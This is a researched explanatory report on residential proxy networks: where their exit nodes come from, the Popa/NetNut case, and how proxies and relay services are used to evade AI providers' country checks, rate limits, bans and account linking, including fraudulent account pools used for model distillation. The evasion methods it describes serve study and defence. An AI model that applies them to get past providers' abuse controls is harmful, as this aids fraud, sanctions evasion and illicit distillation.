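# Residential proxy networks and the evasion of AI API abuse controls

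## What is a residential proxy, and what does an AI provider check?

A residential proxy is a service that routes a customer's internet traffic through a device on someone else's home connection, so websites see the household's IP address instead of the customer's. A mobile proxy does the same through phones or SIM cards on a mobile carrier's network. Businesses use these services to collect data from websites that block automated visitors. Criminals use them too. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) describes hackers and spies whose attacks seem to come from quiet American suburbs.

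Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), refuse service to some countries, cap each customer's usage, and ban customers who break their rules. How much a borrowed home IP address helps someone evade these limits depends on what else the companies check.

### What a server learns from a connection

Every connection to a server carries an internet address so that the server can reply. Public registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, and network operators often give individual addresses descriptive names. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, a study from the web security company Cloudflare, searched these names across all of IPv4, the older and still dominant address system, for words that indicated how an operator used an address. They warn that operators maintain some of these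 records by hand and let them become outdated.

Location is a looser inference, because the commercial databases that match blocks of addresses to countries and cities make mistakes. In *OpenAI API 403 Error from GCP asia-northeast3 Region*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, a developer running software in a Seoul datacentre complains that OpenAI suddenly began refusing requests from an unchanged set-up because they appeared to come from an unsupported country. The developer blames a wrong location record. That is one user's diagnosis, but it shows how a customer can fail a country check without having moved.

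A server can also use the owner's name to identify the type of address. Cloud and hosting companies hold datacentre addresses, home broadband providers hold residential ones, and phone carriers hold mobile ones. Few people browse the web from a datacentre, so many sites treat traffic from there as suspicious. Many also use an IP reputation service, which scores or lists addresses by how likely they are to carry abuse. Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the network security company Infoblox, say evading such systems is one of the main reasons attackers value residential proxies.

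Home and mobile addresses are also awkward to block because many people may share one. IPv4 has room for only 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded by installing carrier-grade NAT (network address translation), which can put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single public address, usually without their knowing it. The practice is common on mobile networks and across much of Africa and Central and Southeast Asia.

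Carrier-grade NAT puts many users behind one address, so blocking it because of one abuser cuts off all of them. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers applied rate limits to these addresses three times as often as to others, although the median share of bot requests was almost the same (4.8 per cent against 4.7) and the mean was lower (7 per cent against 13.1). These shares are estimates from Cloudflare's own bot scoring, but they suggest that counting requests by address penalises sharing more than abuse. Anyone who rents a mobile proxy benefits because site owners are reluctant to block an address that many people use.

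### One request, from customer to destination

In *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the usual route of a request through a residential proxy network. The customer's software sends the request to a gateway, a server that the proxy operator runs, and can ask for an exit in a particular country or city. The gateway picks a suitable exit node, a home or mobile device enrolled in the network, and passes the request to it. The exit node makes its own connection to the destination, and the response returns by the same route.

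| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The gateway, the destination, and the exit node's address if the customer looks it up | Whose home the exit node is in |
| Gateway operator | The customer's account and incoming address, the exit node, the destination | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| Exit node | The gateway and the destination | Who the customer is; the contents of encrypted traffic |
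| Destination | The exit node's address, its network owner and rough location, and everything in the request itself | The customer's own address |

Huang and colleagues ran exit nodes for three services in the United States and China to see what traffic passed through them. They recorded 116 million traffic flows to 188,000 addresses and could read the unencrypted traffic, from which they collected 549,000 distinct spam emails. Requests to an AI provider are encrypted, so an exit node carrying them would reveal that somebody was using the provider, and roughly how heavily, but not the prompts.

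In the same experiment, the researchers first tried to run exit nodes on cloud computers, and all three services refused with a message that the address did not qualify. However, all three accepted servers at an American university, and two accepted some Chinese cloud machines that their sellers advertised as residential. An address sold as "residential" may therefore not belong to a home.

Address rotation means changing the exit node during use. A customer can usually keep one exit node for a while, often five or ten minutes, or switch much more frequently. The supply of addresses is large. Huang and colleagues sent 58.5 million test requests through two services to their own web servers, and the requests arrived from 2.1 million different addresses. The number of devices was probably smaller, because home addresses change from time to time. If a website allows *L* requests a minute from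 each address, a customer who spreads traffic over *N* addresses can send up to *N* × *L* requests a minute.

Commercial VPNs and the anonymity network Tor also replace the customer's address, but a site can often tell that the new address belongs to such a service. Sundvall and Brunsdon distinguish residential proxies on this basis, because they leave the site's operator confident but mistaken about who is connecting. The company selling a residential proxy may not run the network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that one large network, NetNut, let resellers market it under their own brands, and that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors. Several companies can therefore stand between a customer and an exit node, and the device's owner may not know about any of them, because some networks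 rely on hidden software.

### Keys, accounts and organisations

Software sends prompts to an AI model and receives its answers through an application programming interface (API). To use one, a customer opens an account, joins or creates an organisation, arranges payment and generates an API key, a secret string sent with every request. An OpenAI organisation contains projects, and according to *Managing projects in the API platform*, OpenAI's guide, project members create keys inside them. Each key can therefore be traced to one organisation and its billing.

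OpenAI's *Error codes* lists the reasons the API rejects requests, including a wrong or revoked key, a user who belongs to no organisation, exhausted credit, a spending cap and too many requests. Only the country check and the list of permitted addresses that customers can set up to protect their own keys depend on the IP address. A residential proxy does not get around the other checks, because the request carries the key whichever home connection it passes through.

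### Rate limits, regional restrictions and misuse detection

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make in a given period, or how many tokens they can use, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard allowance for the model Claude Fable 5.2 is 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. The allowance refills continuously instead of resetting each minute, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one a second. A separate ramp limit lets an organisation's usage rise each minute by at most one set step above its recent peak. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 in the lowest standard tier and $200,000 in the highest. Some new organisations start below all these limits while they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of its defence against fraud.

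Anthropic applies all of this to the organisation. OpenAI likewise sets its limits by organisation and project, and raises them as an organisation buys more credit. Changing IP address does not affect these counts, so someone who uses the same key from a thousand residential addresses still has one allowance.

Adding organisations does raise the total, so abusers build account pools, which are sets of accounts that one operator runs. The operator spreads requests across the accounts and replaces any that the provider bans. A provider that finds a hundred accounts behind one datacentre address has good reason to suspect a single owner, but residential proxies let the operator give each account a different household's IP address.

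Regional restrictions, under which a provider refuses users in certain countries or companies with owners there, depend much more on the address. An exit node in a permitted country can get a request past a check that looks only at where it comes from, but the provider has other signals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that a payment method from outside the supported countries will also lead to a block. It adds that people who have returned from an unsupported country may still see the error, and advises them to clear their browser's cookies. This suggests the website checks something stored on the device as well as the address.

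In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its sales ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that company operates. Anthropic objected that firms from China and elsewhere were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Such a subsidiary can break the rule from its own office connection without disguising its location, so Anthropic can enforce the rule only by finding out who its customer is.

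Misuse detection examines what an account does. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on how much violating use accumulates across the whole account, and that repeated violations can lead to a ban. Rotating IP addresses does not reduce that total, but dividing the work among many accounts does, because each account then shows only a little of it. Providers respond with account linking, which means inferring from shared payments, devices, timing, infrastructure or content that one operator controls many accounts.

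Much of the evidence on account linking comes from cases of distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Illicit distillation uses the outputs of another company's model, gathered covertly and against that company's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would hardly look unusual on its own. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through correlated IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. For DeepSeek, it also cites shared payment methods and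 coordinated timing. A residential proxy can disrupt IP address correlation, but it does not change payments, timing or content. Anthropic does not say how much each signal contributed, so its account does not show how much an operator gains by hiding the address alone.

### Two different things called a proxy

Reports on AI abuse often use "proxy" for things that don't necessarily involve home internet connections. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* calls the sellers of cheap Claude access "proxy networks". Anthropic writes of "commercial proxy services", and a White House memo quoted by Lawfare refers to "proxy accounts". MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, covers commercial services that resell access to AI models. Most of these phrases describe a relay service, which takes a user's AI requests and forwards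 them through accounts it controls. Chinese developers call it a "transfer station". Willison (2026) describes the usual arrangement as resale through a pool of API keys from various sources.

Someone using only a residential proxy still sends their own API key, so the provider can identify the account but sees the wrong location. A relay service user needs no account with the provider. The relay operator forwards each prompt with one of its own keys, so the provider sees only the operator's account and server. If that server is in a permitted country, a user in a restricted country gets past the country check without using a home connection. The relay operator also has to handle prompts and answers in readable form, whereas a residential proxy operator can't read them if the traffic is encrypted. Tom's Hardware reports that relay operators collect this text and resell it as training data.

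A relay operator can also use residential proxies. If all its accounts connect from one server, the provider can easily link them. If it sends each account's traffic through a different exit node, the provider sees a household's IP address and an account holder, but neither leads to the person who wrote the prompt.

There is little published evidence on the use of residential proxies to evade AI providers' controls. Zilan Qian, writing in ChinaTalk (2026), found that each control American companies added, from blocking by location to phone, card and live identity checks, led to a trade in evading it. Schmalbach, a software developer who summarises that investigation, lists proxy networks among the businesses behind the relay trade, along with account merchants, card merchants and services that pass SMS verification. In that list, "proxy networks" most likely means sellers of IP addresses,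 but the term is used loosely and could mean other resellers. Anthropic describes one "proxy network" that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. By that description it was a relay service, and Anthropic does not say whether any of its traffic came through home internet connections.

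## Where do the home connections come from, and who rents them?

Residential proxy operators always need new exit nodes, because people switch devices off, delete apps and get new addresses from their internet providers. Operators pay people to share a connection, pay developers to put proxyware in free apps, or arrange for it to be preinstalled on TV boxes. Some also use devices that criminals have infected. Mobile proxy operators can buy phones and SIM cards instead of recruiting people.

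### Paid apps, free apps and smart TVs

Bandwidth-sharing apps pay users to let other people's traffic pass through their internet connections. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, reports on an investigation of the trade by the non-profit Digital Citizens Alliance and the security firm risk3sixty. The investigators describe one such app, Honeygain, as a popular way for students to earn extra money. They saw traffic tied to a bank under US sanctions among the connections it carried.

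People who join knowingly may still not know who is selling their connection. Researchers at the security firm Silent Push signed up one of their own devices with the bandwidth-sharing service Peer2Profit, then found the device's address in the pool of another company, Astroproxy (*How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*).

Many more devices join through free apps. The operator pays developers to include its software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package of code, in their programs. Infoblox finds such kits in VPNs, screensavers, PDF viewers and break reminders, according to *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Infoblox also reports that 65 per cent of its customers, mostly organisations, had something on their networks looking up domains related to residential proxies.

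Android is the main platform. In *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*, Clark, Guan and Liao (2026) assembled 3,781 Android apps containing proxyware from eight commercial networks. They built on an earlier collection by Mi and colleagues, who found that the apps often had misleading consent dialogs or none.

Smart TVs are a newer source. *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* (Sutter, 2026) describes a study by Sutter's employer, Spur, which tracks residential proxy networks and sells the data. Spur unpacked 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions and found files from known proxyware kits in 2,058 of them, including more than 42 per cent of the LG apps. Most of the kits came from Bright Data, one of the largest residential proxy companies. Bright Data or businesses using its name had also published 367 of the apps, so Sutter suspects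 that some of the games and screensavers exist mainly to carry the kit.

These apps ask permission. The Pac-Man game for Samsung televisions, for example, lets the user choose between watching ads and sharing the connection. Sutter objects that the prompt appears only once, that the proxyware can keep running after the user closes the app, and that a child with the remote control can accept for the whole household. Amazon already bans apps that provide this service to third parties. LG said in July 2026 that it would suspend apps whose developers did not remove the sharing option (Krebs on Security, 2026).

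A television that relays traffic can also reach other devices in the home, unless the software stops it. Sutter found that Bright Data's kit had a list of private network addresses it refused to contact, and found no comparable list in the samples from two competitors, Massive and Oxylabs. Both companies gave answers that the television's owner can't check. Oxylabs said it blocks such access in both its servers and its kit, and that updates take time to reach televisions. Massive said its controls are mainly on its servers.

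### TV boxes and infected devices

Online shops sell unbranded Android TV boxes advertised as offering hundreds of subscription channels for a single payment. Some arrive with proxyware installed, and others show the channels only after the user installs apps that contain it. In July 2025, Google sued the alleged operators of Badbox 2.0, a network of such devices, saying that they had compromised more than 10 million uncertified Android devices. Synthient, a start-up that helps companies detect residential proxies, has traced more than 1.3 million Android devices with a hidden backdoor to one company, Videostrong.

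Other devices join after an attacker breaks into them. By October 2025, the Aisuru botnet, a group of infected devices controlled together, had spread to at least 700,000 routers, cameras and other poorly secured devices, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Its operators were first known for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which all the devices flood a target with junk traffic at once. One attack on Krebs's site reached 6.3 terabits a second, and later attacks approached 30. The outgoing traffic was heavy enough to disrupt service for the neighbours of infected households, so large internet providers began sharing lists of the botnet's control servers, and US and European authorities began paying attention.

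The operators then changed their malware to make the devices easier to rent to residential proxy services. Krebs describes this as a quieter and more sustainable business. A camera that relays a little traffic for a paying customer causes no outage. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, told Krebs that he had scanned a single residential proxy seller's pool and found a one-to-one match with addresses he had already mapped to Aisuru.

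Botnet operators can also install ordinary commercial proxyware on the devices they control and collect a commission for each installation. A consent screen doesn't prevent this, because the person controlling the device isn't its owner. A residential proxy company that requires consent can therefore still have infected devices in its pool.

Renting exit nodes can even help criminals infect more devices. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the builders of another botnet, Kimwolf, used exit nodes of the Chinese network IPIDEA to reach the home networks behind them and infect other Android devices there. By January 2026 Kimwolf had spread to more than 2 million devices. Others adopted the method too. In Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?*, the port that Android devices use for remote debugging ranks third among all ports in the traffic of one large network, behind only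 the two used for ordinary web traffic.

Researchers disagree about how much of the supply counts as infected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* argues that very few exit nodes carry malware and that most run software that seems normal. Synthient believes the trade relies largely on people who never consented. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define malware. The institute's group without malware includes TV boxes that join a network as soon as someone plugs them in, while Google calls the hidden software on such boxes malware.

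### SIM farms

A SIM farm is a rack of phones or mobile modems, each with its own SIM card, that an operator connects to ordinary carrier networks. The operator rents out the connections as mobile proxies. No household is involved, but websites are reluctant to block the farm's traffic because it comes from the same shared addresses as the carrier's real customers.

Help Net Security's *A single platform powers SIM farm proxy networks across 17 countries* covers an investigation by the firm Infrawatch, which traced many SIM farms to ProxySmart, a software platform from Minsk. Infrawatch found 87 ProxySmart control panels exposed on the internet and connected them to at least 94 locations, 24 commercial sellers and 35 mobile carriers. The U.S. farms were in 19 states. Operators usually try to hide their panels, so the real number of panels is probably higher.

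ProxySmart supplies the software for running the phones, signing up customers and taking payment, and charges by the number of SIM cards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover ProxySmart Software Powering 90+ SIM Farms*. Infrawatch thinks this makes the business much easier to enter. Infrawatch also found little sign that many of the sellers check their customers properly, SC Media reports.

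ProxySmart disputes the findings. The company describes its product in Datacentre Solutions' *Understanding ProxySmart’s data path proxy infrastructure* as a way to route legitimate traffic reliably through mobile networks, and offers to show qualified researchers most of its code under a non-disclosure agreement. TechRadar's *SIM-Farm-as-a-Service* quotes an investigator who blames a "legal grey area" for the farms' growth. Carriers have an interest in finding the farms, and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, is working with Virginia Tech on ways to detect them.

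### The Popa case

Popa is proxyware that runs mainly on Android phones and TV boxes. In June 2026 several security firms published evidence that it supplied exit nodes to NetNut, a residential proxy service owned by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Two weeks later Google Threat Intelligence Group, which uses the names NetNut and Popa for the same network, estimated that the network had at least 2 million devices, and the FBI seized hundreds of related domains.

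Popa does little except relay traffic. When the host app starts, Popa contacts one of a small set of internet domains, which directs it to a working server. It registers the device there, keeps an encrypted connection open and forwards whatever requests arrive. The operators can replace a server without updating the app. XLab, a Chinese security company, described Popa in 2025 as an add-on for Vo1d, a malware campaign against TV boxes, but did not link it to a company that sold the connections.

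Qurium (2026), which hosts websites for public-interest media, started with the domains XLab had listed. It found others with the same naming pattern and ended with 46 control domains, more than 300 servers, and close to 5,000 software samples that used them. After Google and its partners disabled many of the domains in June 2025, someone registered dozens of replacements within two weeks. A much older domain, which had belonged to NinjaTech since January 2020, joined the replacements. NinjaTech's website had advertised an SDK for making money from users' idle bandwidth.

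Latvian company records show that NinjaTech was registered to Moishi Kramer, who helped build NetNut and is now a senior executive there. Qurium also found a Popa component inside RoboVPN, a consumer VPN from a business unit of Alarum, and showed that NetNut and Popa server names had shared hosting over several years. When Qurium ran the installer of MediaGet, a free program for downloading films and games, on a test machine, the machine registered with a Popa server and began to receive other people's requests. Qurium says that no single piece of this evidence would be enough to tie Popa to a particular company, and bases its case on the combination.

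In a more direct test on 17 June 2026, Synthient sent a request with a distinctive label into NetNut's commercial gateway, as a customer would. The request came out of a device that Synthient had enrolled in Popa and arrived at a server that Synthient also controlled. Synthient's *Popa* adds that 18 apps containing an early form of the software, in samples from 2020 to 2026, contacted a server under NetNut's domain. Krebs quotes Synthient as saying that the test proved NetNut's use of Popa beyond doubt, but its published report concludes only that at least some Popa devices carry NetNut's traffic. The report says the test doesn't show who distributes the software or whether NetNut knows which apps contain it.

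Kramer denied the main conclusion. He told Krebs on Security that NinjaTech had stopped operating about five years earlier, after selling an SDK called Popa that was meant to run only with the user's consent. He said buyers and resellers could have changed or rebranded it since, and that its original developer had no control over that. He also said that neither he nor NetNut runs the Popa infrastructure, and that he doesn't know who registered the June 2025 domains.

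Alarum rejected the word "botnet", saying the software provides "bandwidth-sharing functionality" and does not turn devices into "malware-controlled systems". It accused Qurium and Synthient of inaccurate claims and faulty deductions. It also said NetNut emphasises notice and consent, checks its customers and monitors for misuse. After the FBI's seizure, the company's lawyer, Omer Weiss, said Alarum would cooperate and wanted anyone who had misused its infrastructure held to account.

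Part of Kramer's explanation fits the evidence. Code he sold years ago could have reached piracy apps without his help, and residential proxy operators often buy capacity from each other. Synthient has seen Popa devices relay traffic for IPIDEA as well as NetNut. RoboVPN is harder to explain this way, because a unit of Alarum ran it. The test through NetNut's gateway also means NetNut's customers were using Popa devices in June 2026, whoever operated the servers in between.

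Whether to call Popa a botnet depends largely on consent, since an app such as Honeygain does much the same thing with its users' agreement. Synthient found that the newest version of Popa can display a consent prompt, but that none of the more than 20 app publishers it examined used it. Qurium found consent functions in the code that the apps never called. Both looked at a limited set of apps, and others may have asked for consent, but neither Alarum's statement nor Kramer's names one that did.

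The customer checks are also in dispute. Spur reported in June 2026 that an individual could buy access from NetNut without proving any link to a company, and that firms reselling its connections under other names typically checked nothing. Google observed 316 separate criminal and espionage groups using suspected NetNut exit nodes in one week that month. Even careful checks would miss some abusers, but effective checks would be unlikely to miss so many.

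### Lawful uses and consent rules

Residential proxy companies list many lawful reasons for renting home connections. Retailers compare competitors' prices as a local shopper would see them. Advertisers check that their advertisements appear where they paid for them, and web developers test how a site looks from another country. The companies also mention market research, academic work and journalism. Many of these tasks, like abuse, need a household's IP address because a website may block a visitor from a datacentre or show it something different.

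The larger companies say they obtain home connections honestly. Bright Data told Krebs on Security that everyone in its network opts in through a dedicated screen and receives something in return, that it vets every customer, and that its practices have gone through a second independent audit by the accounting firm PwC. Oxylabs, which owns Honeygain, says it accepts only apps approved under its partnership programme and commissions outside security tests. Spur criticizes both companies but acknowledges that, unlike most competitors, they hold video calls with customers and forbid resale.

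These rules reduce abuse but do not end it. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that the criminal group Scattered Spider used both Bright Data's and Oxylabs' networks for phishing and for trying stolen passwords. Careful sourcing by one company also does not protect users from the others. The MediaGet program that Qurium tested contained kits from Bright Data and two other companies alongside Popa, so a person who agreed to one of them would also have joined a network that did not ask for consent.

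### How many exit nodes are there?

Most estimates come from organisations with a commercial or legal interest in the subject, and they count different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Figure | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur, in Krebs on Security | Residential proxy addresses seen over 90 days in 2025 | 250 million | Sells data on residential proxies |
| Digital Citizens Alliance and risk3sixty, in Muncaster | US connections that end up in the trade each year | At least 20 million | Campaigning non-profit and an investigations firm |
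| Lumen, in Krebs on Security | Addresses in Popa each day | 1.5 to 2.5 million | Network carrier that helped disrupt NetNut |
| Nokia Deepfield, in Krebs on Security | Addresses at 26 Popa relay servers in one day | 750,000 | Sells network security |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Devices in NetNut's network | At least 2 million | Maker of Android; led the action against NetNut |

Counts of addresses over a long period are much higher than counts of devices. A home that gets a new address every day would add 90 to a 90-day total like Spur's. Adding up the networks' counts also overstates the supply, because the networks share addresses. Of the 26 million residential addresses that the Digital Citizens Alliance and risk3sixty tracked over 30 days, nearly half appeared at more than one seller.

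Synthient found that each Popa device receives a list of relay servers to connect to, so multiplying the number of devices per server by the number of servers could count the same device many times. Nokia researcher Jérôme Meyer thinks each server handles between 35,000 and 60,000 devices at once, and knows of at least 359 servers. Multiplying even the lower figure gives about 12.6 million devices, several times Lumen's count. Meyer says only that the total may be far above Lumen's estimate.

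Bright Data and Oxylabs dispute Spur's October 2025 estimates of their networks, which were 11.9 million and 6.8 million addresses respectively. Bright Data called the estimates dramatically overstated and suggested that other sellers might be passing off their addresses as its own. Oxylabs said its pool had grown, but much more slowly than Spur claimed. Krebs later corrected the article because an earlier version used Spur figures that included fixed addresses at the carrier AT&T, so a counting error may explain part of the dispute.

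Google's and Lumen's estimates of Popa's size are the most useful here. They used different measures but both came to around 2 million. Both companies also worked against the network, and Google calls this kind of estimate extremely challenging.

### Scraping, and why a cap per address fails

Companies that train AI models need a great deal of scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Many websites now block known datacentre addresses or put their content behind a login, so companies that collect data for AI have turned to residential proxies. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, told Krebs on Security that AI had given the residential proxy business a veneer of legitimacy. Reddit sued Oxylabs and several other companies in October 2025, alleging that they had disguised scrapers as ordinary people to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results. Oxylabs replied that nobody should claim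 ownership of public data.

The clearest measurements come from a website that had no account system to fall back on. On 14 May 2026 an unknown party scraped the English-language site of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, a non-profit organisation in Jordan. Qurium's *Opaque Scrapers Hiding in the Crowd* analyses the logs of the event, which lasted about 23 hours:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
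| Requests | 3,593,003 |
| Different IP addresses | 1,340,761 |
| Addresses seen in only one visit | 76 per cent |
| Blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses | 368,362 |
| Average rate across the site | 43 requests a second |
| Peak rate | 368 requests a second |

A single address sending 43 requests a second would break almost any rate limit. The same traffic spread over 1.34 million addresses comes to 2.7 requests per address in a day, fewer than a reader would make by opening three articles. The addresses that returned made a little over two visits each on average, typically more than two hours apart, so they would also have stayed under a limit that resets every minute or hour.

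Limiting requests per block of 256 addresses, instead of per address, would not have helped much. The traffic averages only about ten requests a day per block, and a cap low enough to stop it would shut out real readers where a carrier puts hundreds of customers behind one address. Blocking whole networks or countries would be worse, because the scraper used more than 7,300 networks, with Vietnam, Brazil and India especially prominent.

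Qurium puts the total at about 1.4 million addresses, including those from a second event that month at another site it hosts. It has not established who ordered the scraping or why, so the link to AI remains a guess based on the general demand. Other researchers told Qurium that their own systems classified the traffic as NetNut's. NetNut did not answer two inquiries.

Qurium also changed its mind about how the traffic reached so many addresses. In May it suggested that NetNut might be borrowing addresses directly from internet providers, through equipment inside their networks, and built a small version to show that this could work. In June it pointed to Popa instead. The difference matters to households, because someone whose provider lends out their address has no app to remove, but the website receives the same thin traffic either way.

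A paid AI service can count requests by API key and organisation, so this method alone would not get a customer past the rate limits. A sign-up page is in a position more like the journalists', because its visitors don't have accounts yet.

### Where the traffic goes

Synthient doubts that AI accounts for as much of the trade as the sellers suggest. It calls their new marketing "AI washing" and argues that most of the traffic it sees still serves fraud and other abuse. In May 2026 it recorded requests through residential proxies to about 9.2 million domains and subdomains. Most of these received very little traffic, and most of the activity went to large targets such as Ticketmaster, Google and Walmart. In Popa's traffic, video streaming and media sites made up 41 per cent of the targeted domains, and advertising, most of it probably fraudulent, accounted for 9.3 per cent.

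These figures don't quite settle the argument about AI. Synthient thinks, with moderate confidence, that the streaming and media traffic mixes scraping with attempts to take over accounts, and some of that scraping could feed AI models. One large customer can also change the mix of traffic. When Synthient looked at IPIDEA's traffic in February, the top categories were advertising fraud, attacks on home networks and attempts to log in to Comcast email accounts.

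Qurium got similar results by installing Popa apps on its own equipment in several places and recording the traffic. Qurium's *The uncomfortable truth behind 10 million Popa proxy requests* reports that 70 domains accounted for half of the requests, and that the largest group belonged to companies that track which advertisement led to an app installation. Ticket sellers, online shops and cryptocurrency exchanges also ranked high. The devices relayed thousands of spam emails, many posing as delivery notices in Japanese, which casts doubt on NetNut's monitoring. Another researcher examining the data found nearly 85,000 connections to the registration page of the email provider GMX, probably to open free accounts in bulk. Anyone building an account pool needs many email addresses, though nothing in the data connects these accounts to AI services.

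Neither Synthient nor Qurium names an AI provider among the main destinations. This is only weak evidence that abusers of AI services avoid residential proxies, because even a large campaign would be a tiny share of this traffic. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies were spread over 2 million exit nodes, each device would relay eight. Qurium's test equipment relayed 10 million requests in a few days. Both organisations have published lists of the domains they saw, so other researchers can search them for AI providers' API and sign-up addresses.

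## How is access to AI models resold through relay services?

Relay services sell Claude, ChatGPT and other American models to people whom the providers refuse to serve, and many do so openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants work in this trade. They advertise on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram, and take payment in yuan. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of the 100 relay services it surveyed also accepted cryptocurrency. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and so has an interest in the subject, but most of the services in its survey did not accept cryptocurrency.

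Many researchers buy access through relay services. For *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the code published with papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used a relay service. They then searched for the same relays elsewhere on GitHub and ended up with 17 services that appear in 187 research papers. Most of the people who wrote those papers worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access.

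### Suppliers, relays and customers

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* gives the fullest description of how the trade works. It relies on public discussions among Chinese developers and on informal conversations, so it is better evidence of how the market is organised than of its size.

The people at the top of the chain supply accounts. Account merchants register them in bulk or buy them from others. SMS services provide the foreign phone numbers needed to sign up, and card merchants arrange payment from abroad. Reverse engineers study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection methods have changed. Some suppliers specialise in getting past document and selfie checks.

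The relay operator buys from these suppliers and sells to users. It runs the server, collects the money, and tries to replace the accounts in its pool before the provider flags them. Free software does much of the engineering. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied ran on open-source programs that combine several AI models behind one address. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

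Relay services sell to developers, companies that use AI internally, and businesses that build a model into their own products. Other resellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals on Taobao. The final buyer may be several sellers away from the person who opened the account.

Banning one operator has little effect because few participants run more than one or two links in the supply chain. If the provider closes a relay's accounts, the operator buys more. If the operator gives up, its suppliers still have accounts to sell and its customers still want Claude, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. The bans still inconvenience customers. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote, leaving researchers with experiments that depended on closed services.

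### How prices fall to a tenth of the official rate

Qian says relays usually charge 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic, and that some charge 10 or even 5 per cent of the official price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found even lower prices. The ten cheapest had median discounts of 94 to 98 per cent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but it works out to about 0.13 yuan, or less than 2 US cents, per dollar of credit.

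A relay can charge so little partly because it gets its accounts cheaply. If an account costs the operator *A* dollars and provides usage worth *U* dollars at official API prices before the provider bans it, each dollar of usage costs the operator *A*/*U* dollars. Subscriptions can keep this ratio low because they charge a flat fee, and a heavy user can consume far more than that fee would buy through the API. Qian describes operators dividing one $200 monthly plan among several customers. If that plan provided $2,000 of usage, for example, the operator would pay 10 cents per dollar of usage. If the provider banned the account after a quarter of that usage, the cost would rise to 40 cents. Fast bans can therefore raise relay prices even when they do not close any relays.

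Free credit can reduce *A* further. Okta, which makes login and identity software, found an English-language service charging 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. The service said on its website that it pooled accounts holding bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers. A mistake in its set-up revealed that it had 881 users. Another service attributed its prices to the credit that technology companies give start-ups, which can reach $350,000 at Google.

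Chinese developers call the full business model "one fish, three meals" because the operator profits from reselling access, from giving customers less than they paid for, and from customers' data. Qian could confirm some parts of this better than others.

| Source of savings or income | How it works | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free credit | Operators open accounts in bulk to collect new-customer credit | Okta found a service that advertised it |
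| Resold quota and shared subscriptions | Several people use one account's allowance | Qian reports it from public discussions |
| Corporate and educational discounts | Operators buy at a reduced rate and resell | Qian reports it from public discussions |
| Stolen or fraudulent cards | The accounts cost the operator almost nothing | Qian could not establish how common this is |
| Model substitution | A cheaper model answers under the expensive one's name | Audits found signs of it at some relays |
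| Inflated token counts | The customer pays for more tokens than necessary | Qian could not separate deliberate overcharging from side effects |
| Sale of logs | The operator sells customers' prompts and answers | Qian could not verify that this is systematic, or who buys |

Some of the inflated token use is accidental. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account, and coding tools rely on this discount because they resend long files and conversations with every request. When a relay moves a customer to another account, the customer loses the discount and pays full price again.

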